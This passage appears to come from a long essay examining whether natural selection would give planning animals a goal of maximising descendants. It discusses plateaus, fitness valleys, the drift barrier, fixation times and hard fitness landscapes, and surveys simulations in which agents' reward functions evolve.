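For example, suppose two animals would have 1 and 2 offspring without learning. If learning gives each of them one more, they have 2 and 3, and the better animal's advantage drops from 100% to 50%. This counts as hiding, even though both animals gained the same number. If learning instead adds one offspring for the worse animal and four for the better one, they have 2 and 6, and the advantage rises to 200%. In an experiment with fruit flies, Mery and Kawecki found that learning could speed up evolution in some cases and slow it down in others.

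Learning also affects the ratio most when it brings its full benefit from birth. In one of Paenke and colleagues' examples, the effect is 80% of this maximum when animals learn mostly early in life, and 20% when they learn mostly near the end. If a woman realizes only at fifty that grandchildren would have helped to finish her temple, it is too late for her planning to hide much from selection.

Once every animal can learn the best behavior, fitness differs only through the cost of learning it. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, writes the fitness of an animal that begins with inborn behavior *I* and learns the better behavior *J* as

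*F* = *f*(*J*) − *C*(*I*, *J*)

where *C* is the cost of getting from one to the other. It includes energy, time spent performing badly and mistakes, which range from eating a nasty berry to walking off a cliff. If *J* is the behavior of a fitness-maximizer, then *C* for the temple-builder is whatever the builder loses by having to work out that children are useful. A plateau requires *C* to be close to zero. Mayley adds that even a large *C* will make a behavior inborn only if animals that are close in behavior also tend to be close genetically. That may well fail for goals, since devotion to a temple and a desire for descendants could lead to the same family size while depending on quite different genes.

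Other individuals can also hide differences from selection. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation in groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of 20 genes, at least one member has the correct version. The average organism soon had 16 correct genes, but further progress was slow because a group of such organisms already succeeds 97% of the time. Relatives who arrange marriages and press couples to have children may have a similar effect, since someone with little wish for children then has nearly as many as everyone else.

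### Both effects on base desires

Improved planning can expose one difference between desires while hiding another. These invented numbers of surviving children show how:

| What the person wants | If the person plans badly | If the person plans well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A finished temple | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Descendants | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Among bad planners, people who want descendants have 10% more children than people who want comfort or people who want a temple. Among good planners, they have three times as many children as people who want comfort, who use contraception and avoid the expense of a family. But they have only about 3% more than people who want a temple, who see that they need heirs. Planning therefore makes selection against short-range desires much stronger, as the view that selection would produce a fitness goal requires. It also weakens selection among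 long-range goals, as the argument from patience predicts. Which effect is stronger depends on which desires are common at the time.

Planning can also make an incomplete set of desires useful. A man who cares about his own children but has no inherited concern for his nieces may still help his sister, because he expects her to help his children in return. His concern for his children then contributes more to his fitness, so selection can strengthen it before concern for nieces evolves. But his planning also reduces the advantage of evolving that concern later, because it substitutes for the missing desire, much as learning can supply a trait that genes leave open almost as well as heredity would.

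Hinton and Nowlan mention a condition that limits how far learning could lead towards a fitness goal. Their organisms stop guessing when they find the good network, so they must already be able to recognize success. Tooby and Cosmides point out that an animal can recognize a full stomach or a thriving infant, but not its own fitness. Learning can therefore help selection refine how animals feed themselves and raise young, and some of these behaviors may become inborn. Hinton and Nowlan suggest that some traits that are now inherited may once have been goals of ancestors' behavior. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution (1992)* describes a related phenomenon called shielding, which played a role in the extinction of a simulated population.

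### Observations that would show a plateau

The best test would compare people who all plan well and have goals that will outlast them, but only some of whom want descendants for their own sake. If selection had reached a plateau and no longer favored that desire, both groups would leave equally many descendants over several generations. The genes behind their goals would become more or less common only through genetic drift, which is random change from one generation to the next, so the changes would go in different directions in separate populations with similar customs. If selection still favored the desire, people who had it would leave more descendants, and its genes would tend to become more common in all those populations.

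A small study could easily miss the difference. Suppose families have 2 children on average, with a variance of 1.96, as in the earlier birth-rate example, and wanting descendants adds 1%, or 0.02 children. Researchers would need about 77,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. For an advantage of 0.1%, they would need 7.7 million. Yet in a large population, either advantage could be enough for selection to eventually replace one goal with another.

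Researchers would also have to find out who wants descendants only as a means, which they can't tell from family size alone. They could look at what happens when the means stops being useful. If a city set up a fund certain to finish the temple, builders who had wanted children only as workers would have fewer, while the farmer's family would stay the same size. Selection would then act differently on two goals that it had treated alike for centuries. A new institution or invention can therefore end a plateau without any genetic change.

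A lack of change in people's desires would be weaker evidence. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the undecided genes stopped declining even though organisms could still have gained from correct ones, so a population can stop changing because it lacks suitable variants. To show a plateau, researchers would need to find heritable differences in final goals and show that these did not affect how many descendants people had.

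Birth rates suggest that humans today are not on such a plateau in family size. Many desires that compete with having children, such as those for comfort, travel or a career, are for things people want within their own lifetimes and can't leave to their heirs.

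## Whether selection gets stuck before it reaches a fitness goal

Even if planners with a fitness goal would leave more descendants than anyone else, selection might never produce them. Selection can only spread variants that already exist and that do better than the alternatives around them at the time. A population can therefore stop short of a fitness goal in several ways:

- Every route to the goal passes through designs that do worse than the present one. Biologists call this a valley.
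- Some step along the route makes no difference to fitness, so the population is on a plateau.
- A step helps, but so little that luck matters more than selection.
- The environment changes before a helpful step has spread, and the step stops helping.

It matters which of these is holding a population back. For example, selection can act on smaller fitness differences in a larger population, but this doesn't help on a plateau, where there are no differences in fitness.

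### A valley between two designs

Suppose that animals can have weak or strong foresight, and either proxy desires or a fitness goal. These invented numbers give the fitness of each combination:

| | Proxy desires | Fitness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak foresight | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Strong foresight | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The population starts with weak foresight and proxy desires. At this stage, a mutation for a fitness goal dies out because its carriers are too bad at predicting what will bring them descendants. Strong foresight spreads because it raises fitness from 1.00 to 1.05. Once everyone has it, the same mutation raises fitness from 1.05 to 1.10, so it spreads too.

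Foresight can also have drawbacks. Samuelson and Swinkels cite evidence that humans use an unusually large amount of energy on their brains, that babies' large heads make childbirth more dangerous, and that children take a long time to develop. If such drawbacks lowered the fitness of animals with strong foresight and proxy desires to 0.98, either change alone would be harmful. The population would stay at a fitness of 1.00, even though animals with both changes would have a fitness of 1.10.

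Geneticists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, in which each of two changes can switch the other from harmful to helpful. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) explains that, for traits that each have two versions, if no pair shows this pattern with any combination of the animal's other traits, there is only one peak, so selection can't get stuck on a lower one. The original numbers meet this condition because strong foresight helps an animal whatever it wants.

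A population can sometimes cross a valley by luck. Suppose there are 10,000 animals, and one newborn in 100,000 has a new mutation for strong foresight and one in 100,000 has a new mutation for a fitness goal. Selection takes time to remove these mutations, so at any time about five animals on average have strong foresight and one has a fitness goal. Occasionally, one of these six has a child with both mutations. That child has about a one in six chance of founding a lasting line, because most new lines die out while they are small. If the two genes are side by side, and the new mutation has an even chance of landing on the same copy of the chromosome as the old one, a successful crossing takes about 200,000 generations on average, or five million years at 25 years per generation.

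If the genes are on different chromosomes, the crossing will almost certainly fail. An animal with both changes leaves an average of 2.2 young where others leave 2, but only a quarter of its young inherit both changes. It therefore leaves an average of 0.55 young with the combination, so the number of animals carrying both changes nearly halves each generation.

Learning may make valleys easier to cross. In the model in *Information Theory, Developmental Psychology, and the Baldwin Effect*, the time the fittest mutant needs to take over grows exponentially with the valley's depth if animals do not learn. If they learn from reward while young, as infants do in play, the depth makes no difference. Teaching could have a similar effect in the foresight example. If people learned from their elders to predict well, without needing bigger brains, the first people with a fitness goal would already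 have good predictions to act on. But learning from reward probably helps only if the animal finds steps towards the better design rewarding, and we know of no reward for progress towards wanting inclusive fitness.

Humans already have strong foresight, so if the burden of a larger brain ever created such a valley, human ancestors got past it. A different valley may remain, because an animal that lost its hunger before it had a strong desire for descendants could starve. A lineage could avoid this if the desire for descendants grew first and the older desires weakened later, provided that even a faint desire for descendants raised fitness. Nobody has measured the fitness of these intermediate stages, so it is unknown whether a valley lies between human desires and a fitness goal.

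### Likings that outlast the need for them

Korb and Brumley simulated what happens to likings when prediction evolves after them. They accept Samuelson and Swinkels's account, in which a liking makes up for errors in prediction. But they reject a conclusion they attribute to the economists, that how much an animal likes an act is unrelated to how much the act raises its fitness. They argue that likings probably evolved first, because likings work quickly and need no memory. Animals that enjoyed harmful acts would have died out, so likings would already have matched fitness fairly well by the time prediction evolved.

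Their simulated world is a grid of 41 by 41 squares that starts with 40 agents. Each agent chooses whether to do an act, A. It inherits a liking for A and estimates of its chances of reproducing with and without A. It decides by the same rule as Samuelson and Swinkels's agents. If the chosen option succeeds, a child with slightly mutated values appears on a neighboring square, unless that square is occupied. Korb and Brumley ran each setting 30 times for 501 steps, and replaced any run in which the population died out.

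In Korb and Brumley's first experiment, likings evolved but estimates stayed fixed. The correlation between an agent's liking for A and its number of offspring was −0.0125 when agents overrated A, almost exactly zero when their estimates were accurate, and 0.012 when they underrated A. Korb and Brumley conclude that errors in prediction can create a positive or negative association. But the associations are tiny, accounting for less than 0.02% of the variation in offspring.

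Prediction errors may not be the cause. A was the worse option in the runs with a negative correlation and the better option in those with a positive one. Agents with a stronger liking choose A more readily, so they should have fewer offspring when A is worse and more when it is better, even if everyone predicts accurately. In the runs where agents underrated A, they underrated the alternative by the same amount, so the errors canceled out and left no bias for a liking to correct.

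The second experiment let both likings and estimates evolve, starting at different times. Here are the average likings for A at the end of the runs in which agents initially underrated it, on a scale where reproducing is worth 1:

| Estimates evolved | Likings evolved from the start | Likings evolved from step 150 | Likings never evolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the start | 0.630 | 0.402 | 0.229 |
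| From step 150 | 0.838 | 0.561 | 0.266 |
| Never | 0.876 | 0.705 | 0.231 |

(Where likings never evolved, the agents still differed in the likings they started with, so selection could favor some over others.)

When likings had a head start of 150 steps, they ended at 0.838, close to the 0.876 they reached when the estimates never changed. The 95% margins of error, about 0.04 either way, overlap. Korb and Brumley conclude that a positive association between liking and fitness arises first and that prediction is then "powerless to dislodge it". The table shows average likings, not correlations, but it shows that a strong liking for A persisted after prediction began to evolve.

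A plateau probably explains this persistence. The true chances of success never change during a run, so one option is always better. Suppose A is better but an agent's estimates put it 0.05 behind. Any liking for A above 0.05 makes the agent choose it every time, so agents with likings of 0.1 and 0.8 do equally well. Selection removes mutations that take the liking below 0.05 but not those that strengthen it, so the average can slowly rise. This would explain why the likings in the table are much larger than any plausible difference between the two chances of success, and why they are larger when they have had longer to evolve.

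In a note to their paper, Samuelson and Swinkels call the case where chances don't change trivial, because selection only has to reward the right act or penalize the wrong one. In their model, chances vary from one decision to the next, so a strong liking for an act sometimes leads a good predictor to choose wrongly. If Korb and Brumley had made A the better option in only 60% of decisions, and given the agents information about which decisions those were, a strong liking for A could have become a handicap as prediction evolved.

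The simulation also leaves out most of what a fitness goal would require. Every agent values its own reproduction from the start, and none has relatives to help. Predicting carries no penalty, and agents can't learn from experience. Korb and Brumley plan to add richer predictors, and they think it absurd to suppose evolution would not use memory.

Some real desires may resemble the liking for A. Getting enough air is nearly always good for an animal's fitness, so a planner with a strong desire for air would seldom choose differently from one that wanted air only as a means to having descendants. Selection could leave that desire in place indefinitely. Satisfying the desires for food and sex, however, lowers fitness in many situations. If a planner pursues fitness as a means to something else, its final goals may also be on a plateau.

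### Advantages too small to outweigh luck

The effective population size, *N*ₑ, measures how much genetic drift, or luck, affects which genes a population passes on. It is the size of an idealized population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one, and it is usually far smaller than the actual number of individuals.

Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, describe a limit they call the drift barrier. In species with two copies of each gene, selection cannot remove a harmful variant if its disadvantage is below about

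1 / (2*N*ₑ)

The same limit applies to helpful variants. The smallest values of *N*ₑ that Lynch and colleagues report for any species are around 10,000, which is also a common long-term estimate for humans. The barrier is then 0.005%. If people have two children on average, that is one extra child for every 10,000 people.

The barrier is gradual. According to a standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, one new mutation with advantage *s* eventually spreads to the whole population with probability

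(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*N*ₑ*s*))

when the actual and effective sizes are the same. For 10,000 individuals, this gives:

| Advantage | Chance of spreading to everyone | Compared with a mutation that has no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 in 50 | 400 times |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500 | 40 times |
| 0.005% | 1 in 8,600 | 2.3 times |
| 0.0005% | 1 in 18,100 | 1.1 times |
| None | 1 in 20,000 | The same |

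Even a mutation with a 1% advantage disappears 98% of the time. *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks* notes that early models showed that most beneficial mutations are lost, and that enough new ones arise over evolutionary time for some to succeed.

Selection could still bring a single desire very close to the ideal despite the barrier. In the earlier example of an agent with accurate estimates, a leftover liking of *y* lowered its chance of success by *y*²/2. If about half of all agents succeed, this lowers relative fitness by *y*², which drops to 0.005% when *y* is about 0.007. Selection could therefore reduce the liking to less than 1% of the value of success before luck had more effect than selection. If each available mutation removed only a tenth of the remaining liking, this would happen somewhat earlier, when *y*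 was about 0.016.

A brain could have many such leftovers, however. A thousand of them, each costing just under 0.005%, would together lower fitness by nearly 5%. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, studied how far from the best value a trait settles when many genes affect it. In their model, the long-run average is

(κ × best value + average under mutation alone) / (κ + 1)

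Here κ compares how widely the average would vary if only mutation acted on it with how widely it would vary if selection dominated. It increases with population size. Suppose that 100 on some scale means a perfect fitness goal, that mutation alone would produce an average of 20, and that κ is 9. The population's average then settles at 92. Such a shortfall is plausible, because random mutations would probably spoil a precise goal more often than they improved it. But the model describes asexual species better than humans, because it covers a block of genes that parents pass on without reshuffling.

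The evidence for the drift barrier comes mostly from cells and DNA. The barrier implies that species with larger populations should copy their DNA more accurately. *Wanted*, a 2026 paper on biological noise, reports that mutation rates across cellular life fit this pattern well, with an *r*² of about 0.8. *Half a Century of Controversy*, a 2024 review, reports that sequences controlling when genes are active decay faster in primates, which have small effective populations, than in rodents. Useless DNA also builds up. Lynch and colleagues estimate that in a species with an effective population of a million, a useless stretch must be more than 10,000 letters long before it uses enough energy for selection to remove it.

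The barrier follows from basic genetics, so it must also apply to genes that affect desires. It is much less clear that the barrier keeps humans from having a fitness goal. If wanting descendants for their own sake raised fitness by 1%, that advantage would be 200 times the barrier.

### Running out of time

How long a successful mutation takes to spread depends mainly on its advantage. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) gives the number of generations as

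2 ln(*N*) / *s*

With 10,000 individuals and an advantage of 1%, this is about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years. The approximation in *Sweeps in time*, 2 ln(2*N*ₑ*s*)/*s*, gives about 1,060 generations, or 26,500 years. The second estimate is shorter because mutations that escape early loss tend to have increased unusually fast at the start by chance.

People have probably been planning for much longer than that. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, or 12,000 generations, enough time for six to eleven such mutations to spread one after another. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. If their makers planned, there has been time for at least 70 of these mutations to spread this way. Chimpanzees trim stems before they need them, so some planning may be even older.

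But a mutation has to arise before it can spread. In humans, a particular letter of DNA changes to another about once in 100 million copies. A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies, so a given change occurs about once in 5,000 generations. If it has a 1% advantage and a 1 in 50 chance of surviving, it will arise and spread about once in 250,000 generations, or six million years, which is nearly as long as the human and chimpanzee lines have been separate. If any of 500 different changes would do equally well, the wait drops to 500 generations. So the time that selection needs to produce a fitness goal depends more on how many mutations could provide each step, which nobody knows, than on how fast a mutation spreads.

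As with family size, selection can change the strength of a desire without new mutations if people already differ genetically in how strongly they feel it. In the simulations in *Polygenic Adaptation to an Environmental Shift*, a trait that depends on many genes adapts rapidly after conditions change, although mutations with large effects typically take between *N*/2 and *N* generations to reach every individual, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 10,000, that is 5,000 to 10,000 generations. The average strength of a desire can therefore change long before any single mutation has finished spreading. Lack of time is a weak reason to think that selection could not strengthen people's existing wish for children, but a stronger reason to doubt that it has already produced an entirely new desire.

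The environment may also change before selection reaches a fitness goal. Suppose that 1% of a population has a variant with a 1% advantage. After 400 generations, roughly the time since farming began, about 36% have it. If the variant then becomes a 1% disadvantage, another 400 generations bring it back to 1%. The contraceptive pill has been available for less than three generations, and in three generations the same advantage would raise a variant's share only from 1% to about 1.03%. Selection on variants this weak has had very little time to respond to the pill, although selection can act faster when many genes are involved or family sizes differ more.

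Changes like these should interfere more with selection for narrow desires, such as a taste for one kind of fruit, than with selection for goals close to fitness, which stay useful in many environments. But a fitness goal depends heavily on good predictions, and an unfamiliar environment can make predictions worse until people learn how it works. Change can also free a stuck population. In the foresight example, if more plentiful food made a large brain easier to feed, the fitness of strong foresight with proxy desires might rise from 0.98 to 1.02, and selection could again move the population toward a fitness goal.

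### Paths that are too long to finish

The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev argued in *Genetics* in 2019 that an evolving population can have improvements available at every step and still fail to reach a fitness peak in any reasonable time. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, interactions between genes can turn the mountain that a population climbs into a maze. On some of these landscapes, no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of genes. If the number of steps grows exponentially instead, each added gene can multiply it.

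A landscape with three traits shows how a climb can become unnecessarily long. Write 0 or 1 for the version of each trait that an animal has, and suppose that fitness rises in this order:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

A population at 000 can reach the peak, 100, by changing a single trait. But if it always makes the smallest available improvement, it takes seven steps and passes through every combination. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez describe a general version of this landscape, called the Klee–Minty cube. With 20 traits, its longest climb has 1,048,575 steps, although no starting point is more than 20 steps from the peak. If each step took 1,000 generations of 25 years, that climb would take about 26 billion years.

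On some fitness landscapes, even a lucky population can't find a short route uphill. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs landscapes on which every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long. The traits form a chain of groups of eight, and each group interacts only with its neighbors, so long paths don't require every trait to interact with every other. If each extra group doubled the number of steps, 30 groups would require about a billion steps.

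On other landscapes, climbing is fast. If the best version of each trait doesn't depend on the other traits, a population with 20 traits needs at most 20 steps. If the interactions between traits never form a loop, it needs at most 210. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) proves that two common ways of climbing are also fast when every interaction involves at least one of a small set of central traits.

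Foresight could be a central trait of this kind. If the best strength of each desire depended on how well the animal predicted but not on its other desires, a population would soon reach a peak, though perhaps only a local one. Real desires probably interact more than that, because how much fear is useful depends partly on how strongly hunger or lust pushes an animal into danger. Nobody has measured these interactions, so we don't know whether desires are on a hard landscape. The mathematical results concern the worst landscapes of a given kind, so they do not show that such landscapes are common.

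The best evidence that real populations meet hard landscapes is indirect. According to the Oxford summary, selection on a hard landscape should weaken slowly, following a power law, and long-term evolution experiments are consistent with this. The theory could also help to explain the evolution of costly learning, according to the same summary. For base desires, it would mean that selection keeps finding improvements without ever finishing, rather than leaving the same proxy desires in place forever. As the improvements became smaller, they could also fall below the drift barrier, and chance would then prevent selection from reaching a peak.

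## What simulations that evolve reward functions show

In the experiment with the boxes, the experimenters tried every reward function on a list and kept the best. In other simulations, the reward functions evolve. Agents inherit them from their parents with small mutations, use them to learn during life, and leave more or fewer offspring depending on how they behave.

A learning animal cannot observe its fitness, but it constantly receives sensory information. According to *Learning and evolution*, this information shows only very indirectly how well the animal is doing, but evolution may be able to turn some of it into a reward signal that the animal generates for itself.

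### Inherited goals in a world of predators

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early simulation of this kind, described in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, to find out whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each agent has two neural networks. The evaluation network scores the agent's current situation. Its weights come from the agent's genes and never change during life, so it serves as the agent's base desires. The action network chooses the agent's movements. Its initial weights are also inherited, but learning changes them. If a move leads to a situation with a higher score, the agent becomes more likely to make that move again.

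In Ackley and Littman's simulation, populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end more often than populations with only one of them. But Ackley and Littman left many settings out of their paper and reported no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

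Their world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls to bump into and trees to hide in. An agent sees up to four squares in each of four directions and senses its own health and energy. It can reproduce once it has stored enough energy. A run ends when every agent is dead or after 2,000 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested agents that used short lists of soft if-then rules in place of neural networks. These are the average numbers of steps that the populations lasted:

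| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither | 905 | Not tested |

Agents that simply moved at random lasted 864 steps.

Populations that combined evolution and learning lasted longest with both designs, as in the original. But among the neural agents, they lasted only about 60 steps longer than populations that only learned, which in turn lasted about 110 steps longer than those with fixed behavior. The agents that only learned had no inherited evaluations for selection to improve, so most of the benefit of learning did not depend on evolved goals. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, probably because 2,000 steps leave time for few generations. The choice between networks and rules also mattered more than whether the agents evolved. Roupassov-Ruiz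 and Zuo measured only how long populations lasted, and did not check what the evaluation networks had evolved to reward.

Ackley and Littman followed one successful population for far longer, more than three million steps. At first, agents had to learn that plants were worth approaching. Later, agents were born with a tendency to approach them, which is the Baldwin effect. But this inborn good behavior also protected bad evaluations from selection, an effect Ackley and Littman called shielding.

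Suppose a mutation makes an agent's evaluation network give a high score to being near carnivores. An agent that has to learn how to move will learn to approach carnivores and die. An agent born with a strong tendency to run away seldom gets close enough to learn from the wrong score, so it survives and passes the mutation on. The inborn behavior shields the bad evaluation network from selection, so the population can behave well for a long time while its evaluation networks get worse. This becomes dangerous when learning gains more influence over behavior, for example because agents live longer or because a change makes the inborn behavior unsuitable. In Ackley and Littman's population, shielding contributed to extinction.

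Selection can lose earlier progress in this way. The view that continued selection would produce a fitness goal assumes that desires control behavior closely enough for selection to act on their faults, which may not be true of an animal with good instincts.

### How closely an evolved reward matches fitness

Ackley and Littman's agents had an easy task in one respect, because their evaluation networks received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these determined which agents reproduced and which died. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) removed those inputs and measured how well the evolved reward matched fitness.

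Each of their abstract worlds has 16 states, and the agent moves between them by taking one of four actions. Arriving in a state adds 1, 0 or −1 to the agent's fitness. The agent sees the state's number in binary, which does not show whether the state is good or bad. It inherits an action network, which learns, and a reward network, which doesn't. If the reward network's output for the new state is above 0.5, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action, and otherwise less likely. The agent never receives information about fitness.

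A population has 60 agents. After each agent has gone through all the states 100 times, most of the next generation comes from parents picked in proportion to their fitness, with random changes to the inherited weights. Batali and Grundy ran this ten times in each world and compared the results with agents that inherited their behavior and could not learn. They also calculated the correlation between the reward network's output and the true fitness of each state. After 200 generations, the averages were:

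| World | Fitness without learning | Fitness with learning | Correlation between reward and fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | About 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | About 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | Just over 0.7 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. There, the rules for which states are good and where each action leads are each simple, but together they make it hard to tell which action is best. Selection produced agents that valued good states, and those agents learned how to reach them. In count-flip, the best action was fairly easy to inherit directly, and time spent learning was mostly wasted.

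Even in small-world, the correlation stopped well short of 1, but the agents' reward functions may not have been badly wrong. Four of the 16 states add 1 to fitness and four subtract 1. Suppose a reward network gave one reward for the four best states and a lower one for all the others. Its correlation with fitness would be only 0.82, because it would not distinguish neutral states from harmful ones. But a single move can reach one of the best states from 12 of the 16 states, so an agent with this reward would learn the right action in all 12. It would go wrong only in the other four, where it has to choose between neutral and harmful states. Most of the remaining mismatch would not affect what the agent did, so selection could not remove it.

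Batali and Grundy also tested what happens when behavior cannot become inborn. They gave newborns random weights in their learning networks and let them inherit only their reward networks. The simple learners ended with lower fitness, but their rewards correlated with fitness about as well as before. Another kind of agent learned to predict the reward from each action and chose the action with the highest prediction. These agents lost even more fitness, but their reward networks matched fitness better than when they could inherit their predictions, because without instincts they needed accurate desires.

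This result fits well with shielding. Together they suggest that selection keeps desires close to fitness when animals have to learn much of their behavior from those desires. Humans are born unable to do most of what they later do, so shielding is probably weaker in them than in animals that can walk and feed within hours of birth.

A third kind of agent planned only one step ahead. It learned a model of where each action would lead, applied its inherited reward network to the predicted state, and took the action with the best result. Learning helped these planners significantly only in small-world, and only when they went through the states 500 times instead of 100. Their fitness then rose from 0.38 to 0.55. Simple learners with the same amount of experience reached 0.63 in small-world and also did better in the other two worlds.

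The planners' predictions became slightly less accurate over the generations while their fitness rose. Their models were wrong in ways that improved their choices. As in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, errors in a planner's predictions and errors in its reward can offset each other. This makes an inherited goal harder to identify, because a reward that looks wrong by itself may suit an agent whose predictions are inaccurate.

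### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

Batali and Grundy still calculated each agent's fitness and picked the parents. In Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), nobody ranks the agents or picks the parents. The agents are circles that move around a walled area and eat food by touching it. Eating adds energy, and living and moving use it up. At each step, an agent with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die. The risk of death also rises with age. The population can grow, shrink or die out.

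Each agent inherits two numbers, a weight for food and a weight for movement. Its reward at each step is

*w*(food) × items eaten + 0.01 × *w*(movement) × force used

A child's weights differ from its parent's by random amounts. Half of these mutations are smaller than 0.02, but about 1 in 80 is larger than 1. The child's behavior starts out random, so it has to learn everything from its reward, and shielding cannot occur.

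The populations started with 50 agents and weights close to zero. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, with around 130 to 150 agents alive at a time. In all five runs, almost every agent ended up with a positive weight for food, and most of these weights were above 4. Mutation alone would have spread the weights in all directions, so selection must have favored a liking for food. This is good evidence that the rules of birth and death can create a base desire from almost nothing, at least when agents can already sense the right thing.

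The weight for movement was less predictable. Since movement uses energy, Kanagawa and Doya expected agents to dislike it. The agents evolved a slight dislike of it in three runs, but a strong liking for it in the other two.

An item of food adds 1 unit of energy, and each unit of force uses 0.00002. For an agent's reward to rank outcomes by the energy they bring, the weight for movement would have to be −0.002 times the weight for food, or −0.008 if the weight for food is 4. The weight for movement at least had the right sign in the three runs where agents slightly disliked moving, but it was positive in the other two.

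Kanagawa and Doya guess that a liking for movement helps the young. A newborn that has never eaten gets no reward from food, but it can get rewards for moving, and moving brings it into contact with food. The same liking makes an experienced forager waste energy. An agent in this simulation keeps the same reward weights all its life, so if they are right, the runs may have settled on two different compromises between the needs of young and adult agents. Real animals' desires can change with age, as when a love of play fades.

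Changing the supply of food changed what evolved:

| World | Average lifetime in steps | What evolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 6,310 | Strong liking for food, movement liked or slightly disliked |
| Larger area, same food | 5,718 | Similar, but movement liked a little less |
| Smaller area, same food | 120,668 | Weak liking for food, no clear pattern for movement |
| Food always near the center | 74,318 | Almost nothing |
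| Food that moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | Strong liking for food, movement mostly disliked in all five runs |

Where food was easy to find, agents lived long lives whatever their rewards were, and selection hardly affected those rewards. When staying alive took 50% more energy, 3 of 10 populations died out within about a million steps, and when it took twice as much, 9 of 10 did. Useful rewards therefore evolved in a fairly narrow range of conditions, at least in populations of this size. Agents in the world with moving food lived about as long as those in the baseline world, but Kanagawa and Doya think selection acted more strongly on their rewards because being born in a lucky place mattered less and learning mattered more.

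In further runs, the world also contained food that had little energy or was poisonous, and agents inherited a separate weight for it. The weight for normal food stayed reliable, but the weights for the less important foods were unstable. Desires with a small effect on fitness evolve less reliably, as one would expect from the drift barrier. With only about 140 agents, a desire needs a fairly large effect on fitness for selection to outweigh random drift.

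None of these agents could have evolved a fitness goal. The reward function has no term for children, and a birth affects the parent only through the loss of the energy it gives to the child. In these runs, the reward could therefore at best track energy, which is a proxy for fitness.

### Rewards that parents revise

Selection among random mutations is slow, and rewards can change faster if parents pass on what they have learned. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment*, simulated creatures that do this. They live on a plot 20 meters square among plants that grow, compete and drop fruit. They can eat plants, processed food or each other, collect coins, and give things away. A creature has a child by touching another that is ready to reproduce, and the two parents' genes determine the child's traits, such as its size and which plants it can eat.

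Each creature's reward has many components, each with its own weight. The creature inherits from its mother both the weights and a record of how much reward to expect from each component. When it becomes a parent, it adjusts both based on its own experience and passes them on. Bailey gave the creatures no definition of success other than survival.

Without anyone changing their rewards from outside, the populations gave up a behavior that was rewarding at first but harmful in the end, strengthened a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new objects.

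That flexibility is impressive, but genes do not work this way. If each mother passes on a weight 20% lower than the one she inherited, the weight falls to about a third of its original value after five generations, even if every mother has the same number of children and there is no selection. This process resembles parents teaching their children what to value, so Bailey's results are better evidence about cultural change than about how far selection could take inherited desires.

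Bailey decided against rewarding creatures for each surviving child because such rewards would come too rarely to learn from. Bailey also points out that real organisms often get stuck with poor designs or habits they inherited, so rewards may not converge on the best ones.

### Rewards for the group and rewards for relatives

What evolves also depends on whose success selection is based on. In 2019, Wang and colleagues selected reward networks according to the total return of a group of agents, and the agents became cooperative. Suppose that five agents share a field, and that an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to give every member of the group, including itself, 0.5. The agent loses 0.5 overall, but the group gains 1.5. Selection on the group's total return therefore favors agents that enjoy contributing, while selection on each agent's own return favors agents that don't, if groups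 form at random.

Selection on the group's total treats the five agents as if they were clones. In this example, an agent gives up 0.5 so that the four others gain a total of 2. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors this when the agent's average relatedness to the others is above 1/4. Group selection in the simulation therefore produces more cooperation than would evolve among cousins or strangers. The simulation shows that evolved rewards can include other individuals' welfare, but these rewards track the group's return rather than an individual's inclusive fitness.

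Two other studies wrote fitness into the reward by hand. Abrantes and colleagues did this in 2020. In 2025, Rosseau and colleagues had agents on a network play prisoner's dilemmas with each other, using a reward that counts genetic relatives. Such agents should cooperate with partners related closely enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule. An agent that has to treat all its neighbors alike should go by their average relatedness. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, that average has to be above 1/3. An agent with three siblings and one stranger as neighbors has an average of 0.375 and should cooperate with all of them. With two siblings and two strangers, the average is 0.25 and it should cooperate with none.

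In experiments like these, the designer gives agents a reward based on fitness, along with information about who is related to whom. The results therefore show how agents behave once they have such a reward, but not that selection would produce one. Showing that selection favors this reward would require an experiment in which it competes with other rewards.

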